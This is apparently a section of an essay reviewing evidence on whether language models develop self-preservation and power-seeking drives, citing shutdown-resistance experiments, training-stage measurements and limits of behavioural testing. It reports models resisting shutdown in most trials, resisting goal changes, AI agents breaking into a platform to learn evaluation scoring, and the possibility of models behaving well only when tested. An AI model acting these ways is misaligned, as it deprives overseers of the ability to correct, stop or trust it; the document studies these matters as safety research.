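*SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) also found low rates of self-preservation, resource acquisition, concealment and similar behaviour when seven models acted as administrators of a realistic Linux system, in 2,800 tasks altogether. After correction for scoring errors, each model's rate was between 0 and about 5%. The paper's method detected power-seeking every time models were explicitly prompted to seek power, so the low rates don't seem to come from an insensitive test. Resistance to changes in the model's goal was more pronounced than power-seeking. This loosely matches Gallow's result that random desires favour keeping one's desires but not acquiring resources. However, training models to stick to their original instructions would produce the same pattern, so it may reflect how the models were trained rather than a general fact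 about goals.

The tilt can change a great deal during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 saved versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Each version answered the same 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judged whether the answers contained instrumental reasoning of the kind that convergence arguments predict:

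| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Between the first and last versions in the table, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A larger version of the model showed a similar drop, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

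The size of the peak is less certain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200, little better than chance, though it agreed on 88% for the final version. The researchers also limited answers to a length of 1,024, so if later versions reasoned at greater length, some could have been cut off before the part that would have counted. Still, the prompts and the options they described were the same throughout, so an argument that counts goals would have implied the same answer at every stage.

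### How instructions change the behaviour

The most striking shutdown results come from an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of trials.

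When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. In a follow-up on three leading models, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the models that complying meant continuing to use the command, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

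The last result is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive, which should make an agent resist more when it faces permanent replacement. A simpler explanation is that the models were trying to finish the task and resolved conflicting instructions in its favour. The evidence mainly concerns the goal's scope, which seems to have included the assigned task and any instructions about it, but not the model's own future. A prior over fixed goals can't predict both 95% and 0% for nominally the same agent unless it takes the instructions into account.

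*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of conflicting instructions by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. An AI pursuing an assigned task can also engage in serious misconduct without any desire to survive. When the evaluator METR investigated the AI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, it found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation they were taking was scored.

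### What behaviour can't reveal

Different goals can produce the same behaviour in every situation tested. Belrose and Pope discuss whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They think there may be no fact of the matter, and that a system is aligned in every sense that counts if it behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet. This view is reasonable for situations like those in training. But the CoinRun agent also behaved perfectly until someone moved the coin, and no experiment has tested what a system would do with far more control.

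Good behaviour is even less informative when a system knows it is being tested. An agent that wants to help would follow the rules, and so would one that wants to pass the test now and act differently later, so a low rate of rule-breaking can't distinguish a bias towards obedience from Samin's scenario. A sample also can't rule out rare behaviour. If something never happens in 2,800 independent tasks, its true rate could still be about 0.1%, and at that rate a system that performs a million tasks a day would do it about a thousand times a day.

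The tail is the hardest property to measure, because the outcomes that matter most may never appear in a test. An agent's choices between gambles can show how much better one outcome is than another under a single goal, but only for the outcomes in those gambles. Suppose one outcome in a million is worth a thousand times as much to an agent as any other. A researcher who tests the agent's preferences over 1,000 random outcomes has a 0.1% chance of including one of these rare outcomes, but if the agent gains control over a million random outcomes, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one.
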